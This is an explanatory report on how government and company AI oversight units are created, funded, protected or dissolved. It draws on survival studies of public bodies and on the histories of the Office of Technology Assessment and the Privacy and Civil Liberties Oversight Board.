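# Government AI ethics and safety units: how they are created, why some last and others are dissolved

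## What an AI oversight unit is and how one ends

An AI oversight unit is a body inside or beside an organisation that examines AI systems for ethical or safety problems. It may examine the organisation's own systems, as when a police force asks a committee to review its crime-prediction software, or somebody else's, as when a government institute tests a company's new model before release. Governments and AI companies have set up many such units since the mid-2010s. Some are panels of outsiders that meet a few times a year, while others employ full-time engineers. Nearly all depend on a host, meaning the department, agency or company that supplies their staff and money. A good number have closed, changed their names or lost most of their staff within a few years.

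Can a government set up an AI oversight unit that lasts, and will the unit change what the government buys and uses? The answer depends partly on what counts as the end of a unit, which is not obvious.

### What a unit can do

An advisory unit gives opinions that decision-makers are free to ignore. OpenAI (2025), the company behind ChatGPT, says its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of new models and makes recommendations to its leadership.

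Other units test AI systems and report the results. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes such testing as central to the first government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan. For example, the institutes tested whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. None of the three had regulatory powers. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, still relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to an Ada Lovelace Institute report summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

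A few units can approve or block AI systems. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, has the authority to halt a model's release.

Finally, there are regulators, which enforce the law on others. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a maker up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

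These powers overlap, since a regulator may also test and a tester usually gives advice. One practical way to classify a unit is by what happens when a department or company refuses to go along with it. An adviser can't do anything more if a department rejects its opinion, and a voluntary tester can't test if a company turns it away. A blocking committee can hold up the release, and a regulator can impose a fine.

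### What holds a unit in place

The quickest way to create a unit is for a minister or head of government to decide on one, but a later minister can close it just as easily. The law firm Bird & Bird reports in *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute* that Australia announced the institute on 25 November 2025 and expected it to start work early in 2026, but had not yet released any legislation.

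Public Health England, a British health agency, had no statute of its own, so closing it did not require an Act of Parliament. Its closure is one of six British cases in *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023), a study for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's adviser, had repeatedly heard that an Act was needed and was pleased to learn in June 2020 that it was not. The health secretary announced the closure that August, and the agency was gone by October 2021. Dividing its functions among several successors caused most of the delay.

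Closing a unit takes much longer if a statute created it. The Hearing Aid Council, which regulated the people who dispense hearing aids in Britain, had an annual budget of £1.3 million. But an Act of Parliament had created it, so only another Act could end it. The council's own leaders campaigned for its closure, but it still took five years because nobody would give parliamentary time to so small a matter. The staff eventually got two sections into a much larger health bill already going through Parliament.

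Statutory bodies can still be abolished, even if it takes longer. In August 2010, British ministers announced the end of the Audit Commission, the statutory body that appointed auditors for English local government. The legislation came three years later, and the commission stopped work in March 2015. Parliament can also make such changes easier in advance. The UK Government's *Using the Public Bodies Act 2011* explains that the Act gives ministers a standing mechanism for altering the statutory bodies listed in its schedules. A law may also protect a task without protecting the body that performs it. Public Health England carried out statutory duties that legally belonged to the health secretary, who could hand them to someone else.

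Company units usually rest on company policy, which the board or the executives can change, often without telling anyone outside. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began that way in 2024. Its powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its corporate restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI confirms that the committee may halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

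How much harder is less certain. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which is a weaker requirement than getting permission. An attorney general who objected would probably have to argue in court that the change broke the promise that the committee "will continue" to have its power to halt releases.

### Four endings

Abolition is the simplest ending, in which the body closes and its work stops. This is rarer than the word suggests, because governments often still need somebody to do the work. When ministers abolished the General Teaching Council for England in 2012, its advisory and research functions largely disappeared, but its regulation of teachers passed to a new agency.

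When a unit is absorbed or renamed, its work and many of its staff carry on in another organisation or under a new name. Dalton and colleagues mention British border guards who worked for four differently named organisations over twenty years while doing largely the same job.

A hollowed-out body keeps its legal existence but loses the staff, money, access or publications it needs to work. Freeman and Jacobs, two American law professors, call this *Structural Deregulation* and list its methods: leaving posts empty, going without permanent leaders, moving resources elsewhere, sidelining experts, assigning busywork and damaging an agency's reputation. They argue that it is harder to fight than the repeal of a rule. A repeal normally has to follow a public procedure, and opponents can challenge it in court. Those requirements mostly don't apply to management and personnel decisions, each of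 which may look minor until the effects add up.

It can be hard to tell whether a unit is ending while events are still unfolding, as the American government's AI testing centre shows. The Associated Press reported that in November 2026 the recently renamed centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). White House officials had also asked its staff to report to them informally. Critics saw a threat to the centre's independence, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

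In a change of mission, an organisation continues with a different purpose. The Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public corporation, began with flood control, soil protection and hydroelectric power, and fifty years later was a large producer of nuclear power. An AI unit might keep its staff and budget but switch from checking systems for unfair treatment to promoting the domestic AI industry, which its founders would be unlikely to consider survival.

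The survival rate of oversight units depends on what counts as an ending. Suppose a government founds ten units in one year. Seven years later, two have closed and nobody does their work. Three have merged into larger bodies or changed their names. One has kept its name and website but has two employees left and publishes nothing. Another is busy and well funded but now promotes AI exports. The other three still do what they were founded to do. If only abolitions count as endings, eight of the ten units have survived. Counting mergers and name changes as well lowers the number to five, adding the unit with two employees lowers it to four, and adding the export promoter lowers it to three.

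Scholars of public administration disagree along these lines. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, describe one school that treats an organisation as ended only when it ceases to exist in any form, and another that treats even a new name as an ending, because a politician chose to make the change. When the Dutch government renamed its air traffic agency in 1998, the first school saw an organisation adapting, while the second saw one body end and another begin. Kuipers and colleagues prefer to record every structural "transition", including mergers, splits, abolitions and changes of name, parent organisation or legal autonomy. Their list does not include loss of staff, and either school would count a unit that its host has quietly emptied as a survivor. This matters a good deal for small units that depend on a host for everything.

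### Seven features to look for

Seven features of a unit affect whether it lasts and whether anyone has to listen to it: its legal basis, its own budget line, who appoints and removes its leaders, its function, its outside supporters, its access to systems and information, and its place in the approval steps for buying or deploying AI.

A law can establish a unit without funding it. In June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to write the American testing centre into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, compared with the up to $10 million Congress had provided for 2026. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote to provide the money. The bill's sponsor called the sum "insufficient" and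 offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Even so, a budget line that legislators vote on is safer than a share of the host's general funds, which the host can move elsewhere without a vote.

A government that can replace a public body's leaders may not need to abolish the body. Dalton and colleagues point out that British ministers can replace the heads of almost all public bodies, and that closing a body just to remove its chief executive is very costly. American law once gave some agency heads more protection. A president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that officials who exercise executive power must be removable at will. The court did not decide what happens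 to offices without such power. Congress may therefore still be able to protect the members of a purely advisory AI body, but it could hardly protect the heads of an AI regulator with enforcement powers.

Bodies whose function is to advise, however, are the easiest to drop. Britain had 500 formal advisory public bodies in 2010 and just over 100 in 2022, although some of the others became committees inside departments. O'Leary's *Agency termination in the UK* (2015) found that such bodies were five times more likely than other types to be on the government's 2010 list for abolition or merger. The General Teaching Council fits that pattern, since only its work regulating people lasted.

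Outside supporters matter because somebody has to notice when a unit is failing. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the American testing centre no longer published its reports, and OpenAI, whose products the centre might test, had already urged policymakers to give it more money. But outside support may not be enough to save a unit. The director of the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, publicly condemned the closure of Public Health England, and the government closed it anyway.

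The last two features concern the unit's daily work. A unit with a legal right to inspect a system can still do its job when relations with the developer deteriorate, while one that relies on goodwill may lose access. An approval step is a point in a purchase or deployment where law or procedure requires a review before it can proceed. If a department needs a signed assessment before it can award a contract, officials have to deal with the unit even if they don't value its opinion. If the unit is closed, somebody must then take over the step or formally remove it.

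### Lasting without mattering

Survival and influence are separate outcomes, and gaining one can make the other harder. A committee whose reports change nothing costs little and annoys nobody, so its host has little reason to close it, while a unit that delays purchases will make enemies. A long life is therefore poor evidence that a unit works. Better evidence is a decision the unit changed, such as a delayed release or a rewritten contract.

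Such evidence is often hard to get. In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether OpenAI's committee had ever stopped a release. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), he later testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a delay. The same group found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had any dedicated oversight staff. The committee seems to have some influence, but it is unclear how much.

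Influence does not guarantee that a unit will last, either. The Audit Commission shaped how English councils accounted for their money, but ministers still abolished it. Councils have since paid significantly more for their auditors, and by 2023 the government had committed to restoring some of the commission's functions.

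## Which government bodies are abolished: the survival studies

For most of the twentieth century, American political scientists believed that government agencies rarely closed. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) seemed to confirm this. Kaufman examined 421 agencies that existed within US executive departments in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended. But the sample missed agencies that opened and closed between those years, such as one founded in 1930 and closed in 1950. Kaufman admitted that the sample leaned towards survivors, as Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen point out in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010).

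*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) tracks 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, starting from each agency's creation. They include the Environmental Protection Agency and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. The paper gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent.

British bodies ended about as often. In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) studied 723 arm's length bodies, which are publicly staffed organisations that do government work at some distance from ministers. Between 1985 and 2008, 420 of them (58 percent) ended.

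The two percentages are close, but the studies counted different events. Lewis recorded an ending if an agency closed along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A change of name alone, like that of the American AI testing centre, would not count. Greasley and Hanretty also counted mergers and replacements. When the Apple and Pear Research Council passed its work to the Horticultural Development Council in 2003, they recorded the first as dead and the second as alive. They argue that trust attaches to a particular named organisation, so a successor has to earn it again even if the policy stays the same.

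Neither study counts a body as abolished if it still formally exists but has lost most of its capacity. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, considered including such cases but decided against it because they thought the cases were rare and that deep budget cuts often came shortly before a formal closure. That may be reasonable for large agencies, but a small AI unit can lose most of its capacity when a few people leave.

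### Measuring the risk

The share of bodies that have ended by a certain date can mislead, because a body founded in 1950 has had much longer to fail than one founded in 1995. Researchers therefore use the hazard rate, the chance that a body ends in a given year if it has survived until then. If a government creates 100 bodies and closes ten in the first year, the hazard rate that year is 10 percent. If it closes nine of the remaining 90 in the second year, the rate is still 10 percent. Researchers can also include bodies that outlive the study by counting the years they are known to have lasted, without guessing when they will close.

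Most of these studies use a Cox proportional hazards model. It starts from a baseline hazard, which can rise and fall with age in any pattern. Each characteristic of a body then multiplies the baseline by some amount:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t. Each x records a characteristic of the body, for example 1 if a statute created it and 0 if not, and researchers estimate each b from the data. The hazard ratio is exp(b). A ratio of 1 means the characteristic makes no difference, 0.5 means half the risk in any given year, and 2 means double. Researchers normally assume that a ratio stays the same throughout a body's life, but they have to check this because it isn't always true.

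Lewis estimated b at −0.73 for agencies created by statute, and exp(−0.73) is 0.48, so an agency that Congress created by law was about half as likely to end in any year as a similar one that a president or department created by order.

### Legal protection

Undoing a statute requires another law. A statute can also give an agency defenders in Congress, because the committees that wrote it may want to protect the agency they created.

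Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, looked at further ways of shielding an agency from the president. Agencies that bypassed the White House's normal budget review had an estimated 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 percent for others. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had a 35 percent chance, compared with 25 percent for those without fixed terms. A limit on how many leaders could come from one party more than doubled the chance.

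A party limit doesn't make abolition legally harder, but Lewis argues that such rules help an agency survive by stopping a president from pulling it far from what the typical member of Congress wants. Congress tends to leave alone an agency whose work it likes. This is plausible, but Lewis had to assume the effect on agencies' decisions because he had no measure of what they decided. The evidence for fixed terms is also the weakest of the set, and since *Trump v. Slaughter*, fixed terms offer much less protection to officials with executive power.

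Having a board does not by itself seem to help an agency survive. After allowing for other features, Lewis estimated that agencies with a single head were about three times as likely to last fifty years as those run by commissions. Commissions did well only when they also had protections such as fixed terms and limits on how many members could come from one party.

In the 2002 study, agencies with a separate line in the federal budget had a slightly lower hazard, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The amount of money may matter more. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) studied 142 independent US agencies between 1933 and 2011, of which 74 ended. The quarter with the smallest budgets had about 3.3 times the hazard of the rest. A very small budget line would therefore probably do little to protect an AI unit from abolition.

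The same researchers ranked agencies by legal origin on a four-step scale, from an act of Congress down to a departmental or military order. Each step down raised the hazard of abolition by about 57 percent. This fits Lewis's result, but an earlier, smaller study by Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen found that creation by law had no significant effect on how long agencies lasted. It covered 63 bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. The small sample makes the estimate imprecise, so the study is a reason for caution but does not refute the link.

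Boin and colleagues concluded that there was "no silver bullet" in the design of a public body. In their study, New Deal bodies with a board were at greater risk of abolition than others for about the first six and a half years, and at lower risk afterwards. Bodies outside any existing department followed the same pattern, with the change at about five and a half years. Sunset clauses, which set an end date in advance, had no significant effect, but in the later study of 142 agencies they nearly tripled the hazard of abolition.

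### What the body is for

In Britain, a government with a majority in Parliament can usually repeal a statute if it is willing to spend the time. Greasley and Hanretty therefore asked what besides a statute might protect a body from abolition, and answered with an argument about credible commitment.

Suppose a government wants private investors to build water pipes and promises to let them charge enough to earn their money back. Once the pipes are built, ministers will be tempted to win votes by forcing prices down. Investors can foresee this, so they invest less or stay away. The government can reassure them by letting an unelected regulator set prices.

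A regulator can reassure investors only if it is hard to close. If ministers can close it whenever they dislike a decision, investors have no more reason to trust the arrangement than they had to trust the government's original promise. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that the government's concern for its reputation protects the regulator, because people who relied on the promise would see closure as breaking it.

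The Food Standards Agency is an example of this outside economic regulation. The British government set it up in 2000, after a decade of food scares had damaged public confidence in the agriculture ministry, which was responsible for both promoting farming and keeping food safe. In 2010 the press reported that a new government was considering abolishing the agency. The government kept it but took away some of its functions, including food labelling. A few years later, horse meat turned up in ready meals sold as beef, and both the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

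To test the argument, Greasley and Hanretty sorted bodies by whether their main purpose was to regulate an activity, show that decisions such as arts grants were fair, supply expertise, or represent groups such as consumers. At any given time, regulators were about half as likely to be abolished as representative bodies (hazard ratio 0.50). The published coefficient implies a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.75, so regulators very likely had a lower risk, but how much lower is uncertain. The ratio for expert bodies was 0.76, with weaker evidence of a difference.

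Sorting the bodies required judgement. The two researchers classified them separately, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest by discussion. The data also don't establish that regulators outlast expert bodies, because the margins of error overlap.

Legal form also made a difference. Executive bodies, which run programmes or enforce rules, and non-ministerial departments, which are not headed by a minister, had 0.54 times advisory bodies' hazard of abolition (interval 0.42 to 0.70).

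These ratios can be illustrated by assuming that 43 percent of advisory bodies with a representative purpose survive for ten years, a figure that does not come from the study. If another kind of body has r times the hazard at every age, its chance of surviving ten years is 0.43 raised to the power r. Doubling the hazard, for instance, is like having to survive the same ten years twice, so the chance is 0.43 × 0.43, or 0.18. An executive body has 0.544 times the hazard, so its chance is 0.43 to the power 0.544, or 0.63.

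| Kind of body | Hazard ratio | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory, representative | 1.00 | 43% (assumed) |
| Advisory, expert | 0.76 | 53% |
| Executive, representative | 0.54 | 63% |
| Executive, expert | 0.41 | 71% |
| Executive, regulatory | 0.27 | 79% |

The last two rows multiply the ratio for form by the ratio for purpose, which the model assumes is valid. Cutting the hazard nearly in half reduces closures by only about a third. Out of 100 bodies of each kind, 57 advisory bodies and 37 executive bodies would close within ten years. Using only the interval for legal form, the 63 percent survival rate for executive bodies could be anywhere from 55 to 70 percent.

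An ethics committee would probably belong in the second row, and an AI regulator in the last. The credible-commitment argument may explain why the committee is in the weaker position. Few people outside government will have spent money expecting it to continue, so ministers lose less by closing it.

### New governments and new ministers

American agencies are more likely to be abolished when their founders' opponents take power. In Lewis's 2002 study, the hazard of abolition was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The hazard was highest when one party controlled the White House and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. The published coefficients imply a hazard about 4.9 times as high as for an agency in none of these conditions. Lewis reports a smaller increase,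 236 percent, because he adds the separate effects, which should be multiplied in a Cox model.

One of Lewis's examples is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had annoyed members of Congress with its predictions about cotton prices. Southern conservatives objected to the way its survey of a Mississippi community touched on race, and the conservative Farm Bureau Federation had opposed the bureau for years. When the Republican Dwight Eisenhower became president, the new agriculture secretary closed the bureau and divided its work between two other services.

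Greasley and Hanretty found no such effect in Britain, although they had expected an even stronger one because a new majority there faces fewer obstacles. They measured how far each government stood, on a left-right scale, from the government that had founded the body. A one-standard-deviation increase in that distance barely changed the hazard, and the margin of error allows for a change of at most about 12 percent in either direction. *Agency termination in the UK*, which examined the government's 2010 list of bodies to abolish or merge, also found no significant effect of political turnover.

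They offer three possible reasons. British governments may not build their own preferences into new bodies as much as American politicians do. Each party may hold back for fear that the other will retaliate when it returns to power. Or the bodies may adjust to new ministers well enough that closing them would achieve little.

The last of these seems the most convincing because it fits how the two systems work. Congress often designs an agency so that presidents can't easily redirect it, and a hostile president may then have little choice but to try to abolish it. A British minister can usually replace the head of a public body and keep the organisation. The study period may also have affected the result. Power changed parties only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997, so the result depends heavily on what one government did.

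In Britain, at ordinary levels of public debt, right-wing governments closed more bodies than left-wing ones, whoever had founded them. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James and colleagues (2015) studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. These units, which Greasley and Hanretty had left out, deliver services such as issuing licences. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the media were paying close attention to the agency. Agencies that depended less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat protected.

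Good performance apparently did not protect agencies from closure. Those that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the agencies that replaced closed ones did no better. A good record may therefore not be enough to save a British AI unit, and a cabinet reshuffle could be as dangerous to it as an election.

The American pattern can also occur under parliamentary government. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every agency in the Swedish executive from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise to undo protections their predecessors put in place. In the United States, an agency may not survive even when the party that created it is in power. Of the New Deal bodies that ended, 83 percent did so under a Democratic president and Congress, the combination that had created them. Some had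 been set up to relieve the poverty and unemployment of the 1930s and had little left to do once those problems eased.

### Age and changes of mission

Older theories predicted that an agency would be most vulnerable just after its creation and then become steadily safer as it gained supporters. Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 American agencies, leaving out those meant to be temporary. The risk of abolition started low, peaked at about five years and then mostly fell. In some of their models, the peak came as late as twelve years.

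They attribute the pattern to learning by politicians, who don't know when they create an agency whether it will do its job or follow their wishes. Politicians find out mainly from failures, which are rare. Closing an agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so it makes sense to wait for more evidence after the first failure. The risk of abolition therefore rises as politicians identify the worst agencies, and falls once most of those are gone.

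Another possibility is that founders stay in power for the first few years and protect what they made. Carpenter and Lewis still found the peak after controlling for changes of party, which counts against this. But they had no data on the failures themselves, so the learning explanation is still partly conjecture. The British finding on performance targets also fits it poorly, although a missed target attracts much less attention than a scandal.

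If the American pattern holds for AI units, one founded in 2024 would reach its riskiest period around 2029. Surviving the first two or three years would be fairly weak evidence that it will last.

Large budget deficits made American agencies less likely to be closed, even though politicians often justify closures as a way to save money. Carpenter and Lewis point out that closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay and for moving the work elsewhere, while the programmes usually continue. In Britain, higher public debt went with more closures among bodies in their third to seventh years, but fewer among younger and older ones.

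A threatened unit may try to save itself by adopting a more popular mission. Boin and colleagues tested whether this works by comparing the mission statements in successive editions of the US government's official manual. Changing the mission had no clear effect overall, but timing mattered. Agencies that changed their mission in the year before Congress passed a law affecting them had more than seven times the usual hazard of being abolished, while those that changed it within two years after such a law had a much lower hazard.

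The researchers conclude that agencies do better to wait for clear orders than to reinvent themselves. But the threat may have caused the change in mission, since an agency that expects an attack may be more likely to rewrite its mission. Early changes were also rare, occurring in only about 1 percent of the yearly observations. This evidence is too weak to justify telling an AI unit never to change course before its government does, though the study gives no support to the idea that doing so will save the unit.

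### How far the findings apply to AI units

None of these studies includes a modern AI oversight unit. The most recent data end in 2014, and company committees are missing altogether.

Many government AI units would not have qualified for Lewis's sample even if they had existed at the time, because Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, research institutions, and offices too small to appear in the government manual. The British data cover more bodies like these units, since almost half of Greasley and Hanretty's yearly observations concern advisory bodies, but a team inside an ordinary department would not have counted as an arm's length body. Judging by the results for small budgets and advisory functions, the units missing from the samples are probably more likely to be abolished than those in them.

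The hazard ratio of 0.48 for statutory agencies may partly reflect political support, so passing a law would not necessarily halve the risk for any given unit. When an agency has strong support, Congress is more likely to pass a law establishing it, and the same supporters can defend it later. Lewis's 2004 study controlled for the type of work an agency did and for whether different parties held the White House and Congress when it began. The protections were still associated with longer lives, but the study had no direct measure of each agency's political support.

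The Hearing Aid Council took five years to close, which suggests that a statute can delay abolition even when nobody is defending the body. A law might therefore gain some time for an AI unit that has no supporters, but a government should not count on the full benefit that Lewis found.

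## Two US oversight bodies created by statute

In Lewis's study, American agencies created by statute tended to last longer than others. Two bodies that examined technology for the US government were created this way. Congress has not repealed either statute, but neither body could go on working as Congress had designed it. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, lost its funding in 1995. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost all but one of its members in early 2025.

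### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

In the early 1970s, Congress had little technical advice of its own when voting on projects such as a supersonic airliner, because most of the government's experts worked for the agencies that wanted the money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to fill that gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA was to give legislators early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms.

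The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* describes a board of six senators and six representatives that oversaw the office. Each chamber supplied three members from each party, regardless of which party had the majority. The board chose OTA's director for a six-year term and could also dismiss the director, with no role for the president.

A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could also make one on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could request a study too, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Ordinary members of Congress had no right to request one.

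For each large study, OTA's staff set up an advisory panel of scientists, company representatives, campaigners and others with a stake in the subject. The panel criticised the plan and the drafts, but its members did not have to agree with each other or approve the text. Outside experts then reviewed the draft, and the board decided whether to release it. The finished report normally set out several policies Congress could adopt and the likely effects of each, without recommending one. The process often took a year and a half to two years.

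By the early 1990s the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had about 140 permanent employees, and temporary staff and contractors brought the total closer to 200. It cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself and its support agencies. Two much larger agencies also advised Congress. According to the office's own publication *The OTA Legacy*, the General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programmes, the Congressional Research Service answered legislators' questions quickly, and OTA did longer and more technical studies.

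### Closure without repeal

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 for the first time in forty years. Their campaign platform, the Contract with America, promised to reduce government spending, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* describes the end of OTA's funding as one of those cuts. Congress pays for its own agencies through an annual spending bill, and the bill for 1996 gave OTA only enough money to shut down. The office closed on 29 September 1995, a day before the financial year ended.

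A statute had kept Britain's Hearing Aid Council open for years, but OTA closed less than nine months after the new Congress met. Its opponents could close it without a repeal by leaving its usual budget out of a spending bill that Congress had to pass that year anyway.

The 1972 act remains law. Claremont McKenna College lists five options from the Congressional Research Service's 2020 report, and the first is to re-establish OTA without changing its statute. Congress would have to appoint a board and fund the office.

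### Why Congress chose OTA

The new majority closed OTA to show that it would cut Congress's own costs before anyone else's, and closing a whole agency showed this more clearly than trimming the budgets of several. It could hardly have been a serious attempt to save money, because OTA's budget was tiny compared with federal spending of about $1.5 trillion.

That explains why Congress wanted a cut but not why it picked OTA. Congress was also shrinking two of its other advisers, the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, but both survived. *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018), from the free-market think tank R Street, reports that since 1985 Congress had cut the research service by 29 percent and the accounting office by 41 percent.

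Some Republicans had disliked OTA for years. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, on President Reagan's plan for a space-based shield against nuclear missiles. Carter concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon wanted OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused after outside experts had reviewed the work. The dispute may have weakened support for OTA, but it can't explain why the closure came eleven years later. Republicans controlled the Senate for the first few of those years and didn't end OTA's funding.

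The same objection applies to complaints that OTA's reports came too late to affect votes, since its studies had always been slow and Congress had kept funding them. Slowness probably still made OTA harder to defend, because a legislator who needed an answer that week would have called the Congressional Research Service.

Bruce Bimber, a political scientist, offers a different explanation in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). OTA worked for many committees and for both parties, so taking sides would have made enemies of people it depended on. It survived for two decades by staying neutral. But this also meant that many legislators found OTA useful while few owed it enough to defend it when a new majority wanted to make cuts.

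OTA did have some defenders. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative from New York, won a House vote to keep part of its work going, but the final bill closed the office. Bimber's account still fits the way OTA operated. Its main clients were committee chairs, and the Democratic chairs all lost their positions in January 1995. Most other members had never been able to request a study. The election explains why Congress wanted a cut, and the shortage of committed defenders best explains why it chose OTA.

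An AI unit that both parties trust could have the same problem. Its neutrality makes its advice more useful, but may also mean that neither party thinks the unit is worth defending.

### Attempts to bring it back

Several members of Congress have tried to restart OTA. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against a proposal to give it $2.5 million. The next year House appropriators put $6 million for it in a spending bill, but the final law did not include the money.

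Congress had meanwhile built a partial replacement for OTA, which made OTA's return less likely. In 2002 it asked the General Accounting Office, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to try producing technology assessments. Congress later commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study its need for scientific advice. According to the Congressional Research Service, the academy did not evaluate restoring OTA because GAO was already developing the capacity to do technology assessments. The academy recommended strengthening the existing agencies and adding a small office for a congressional science adviser.

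In 2019, GAO set up a dedicated team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team has continued to study AI, and in 2025 it published an assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects. It has a more secure host than OTA had, because GAO audits the whole federal government and many legislators rely on it. But the team depends on GAO's budget, which House appropriators proposed cutting almost in half in 2025. The final bill left the budget roughly unchanged.

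Not everyone considers the team an adequate substitute for OTA. The Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024), a Harvard report, sets out how Congress could build a successor. No attempt to revive OTA has produced anything comparable to the office that closed in 1995, even though the law needed for such an office has remained in force since then.

### A board that needs three members

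The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has a staff and a budget, but much of its authority depends on having enough members. The 9/11 Commission recommended a board inside the executive branch to check that the government respected civil liberties as its powers grew. Congress created the board in 2004 within the president's office, and the president could remove its members at will. In 2007 the White House extensively edited the board's first report, and board member Lanny Davis resigned. Congress then made the board an independent agency.

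The president nominates PCLOB's five members and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. No more than three can come from the same party. The board needs a quorum of three members to conduct oversight business. It can't stop a surveillance programme, but its members and staff can examine classified records that outside critics never see.

The independent board began with no members. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the Senate did not confirm enough new ones for a quorum until August 2012. The board then became influential fairly quickly. In January 2014 it concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis and should end. Congress ended the programme in 2015, although leaks by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, had already turned many people against it.

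By early 2017 the board had lost its quorum again. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) describes an agency with a single part-time member, waiting for the president to nominate more. The board regained its quorum in October 2018. Including the period since January 2025, it has lacked a quorum for at least eight of the nearly nineteen years since it became independent. Presidents of both parties allowed this, usually by being slow to nominate members.

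In 2025 the White House created vacancies deliberately. On 21 January, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, it emailed board members asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Three of the four members were Democrats. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, refused, and the White House dismissed them. The third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was near the end of her term anyway, according to The Record's *Trump admin tells all Democrats on intelligence oversight board to resign*. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican.

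### What one member can do

Without a quorum, the board could not issue reports or recommendations of its own. For example, LeBlanc said in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that the board had spent several years examining facial recognition at airports and could no longer publish a board report on it.

The agency did not shut down, however. In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board had adopted a policy that allows its staff to publish reports without one. Soon after the dismissals, a spokesman told The Record that the agency had "significant ability to continue functioning" with its full staff and Williams.

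The most disputed result is a staff report from April 2026 on Section 702, a surveillance law that lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans this way, and the FBI can search them. In 2023 the full board split along party lines, and its Democratic majority recommended that a court approve searches for Americans' data. The 2026 report praised the programme and warned that the FBI might be missing threats by searching too little, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). It came out less than three weeks before the law was due to expire, while Congress was deciding whether to renew it.

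Critics said the report reflected the views of one member and should not carry the board's name. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called it "a BethCLOB report". The agency replied that it was following rules the full board had adopted.

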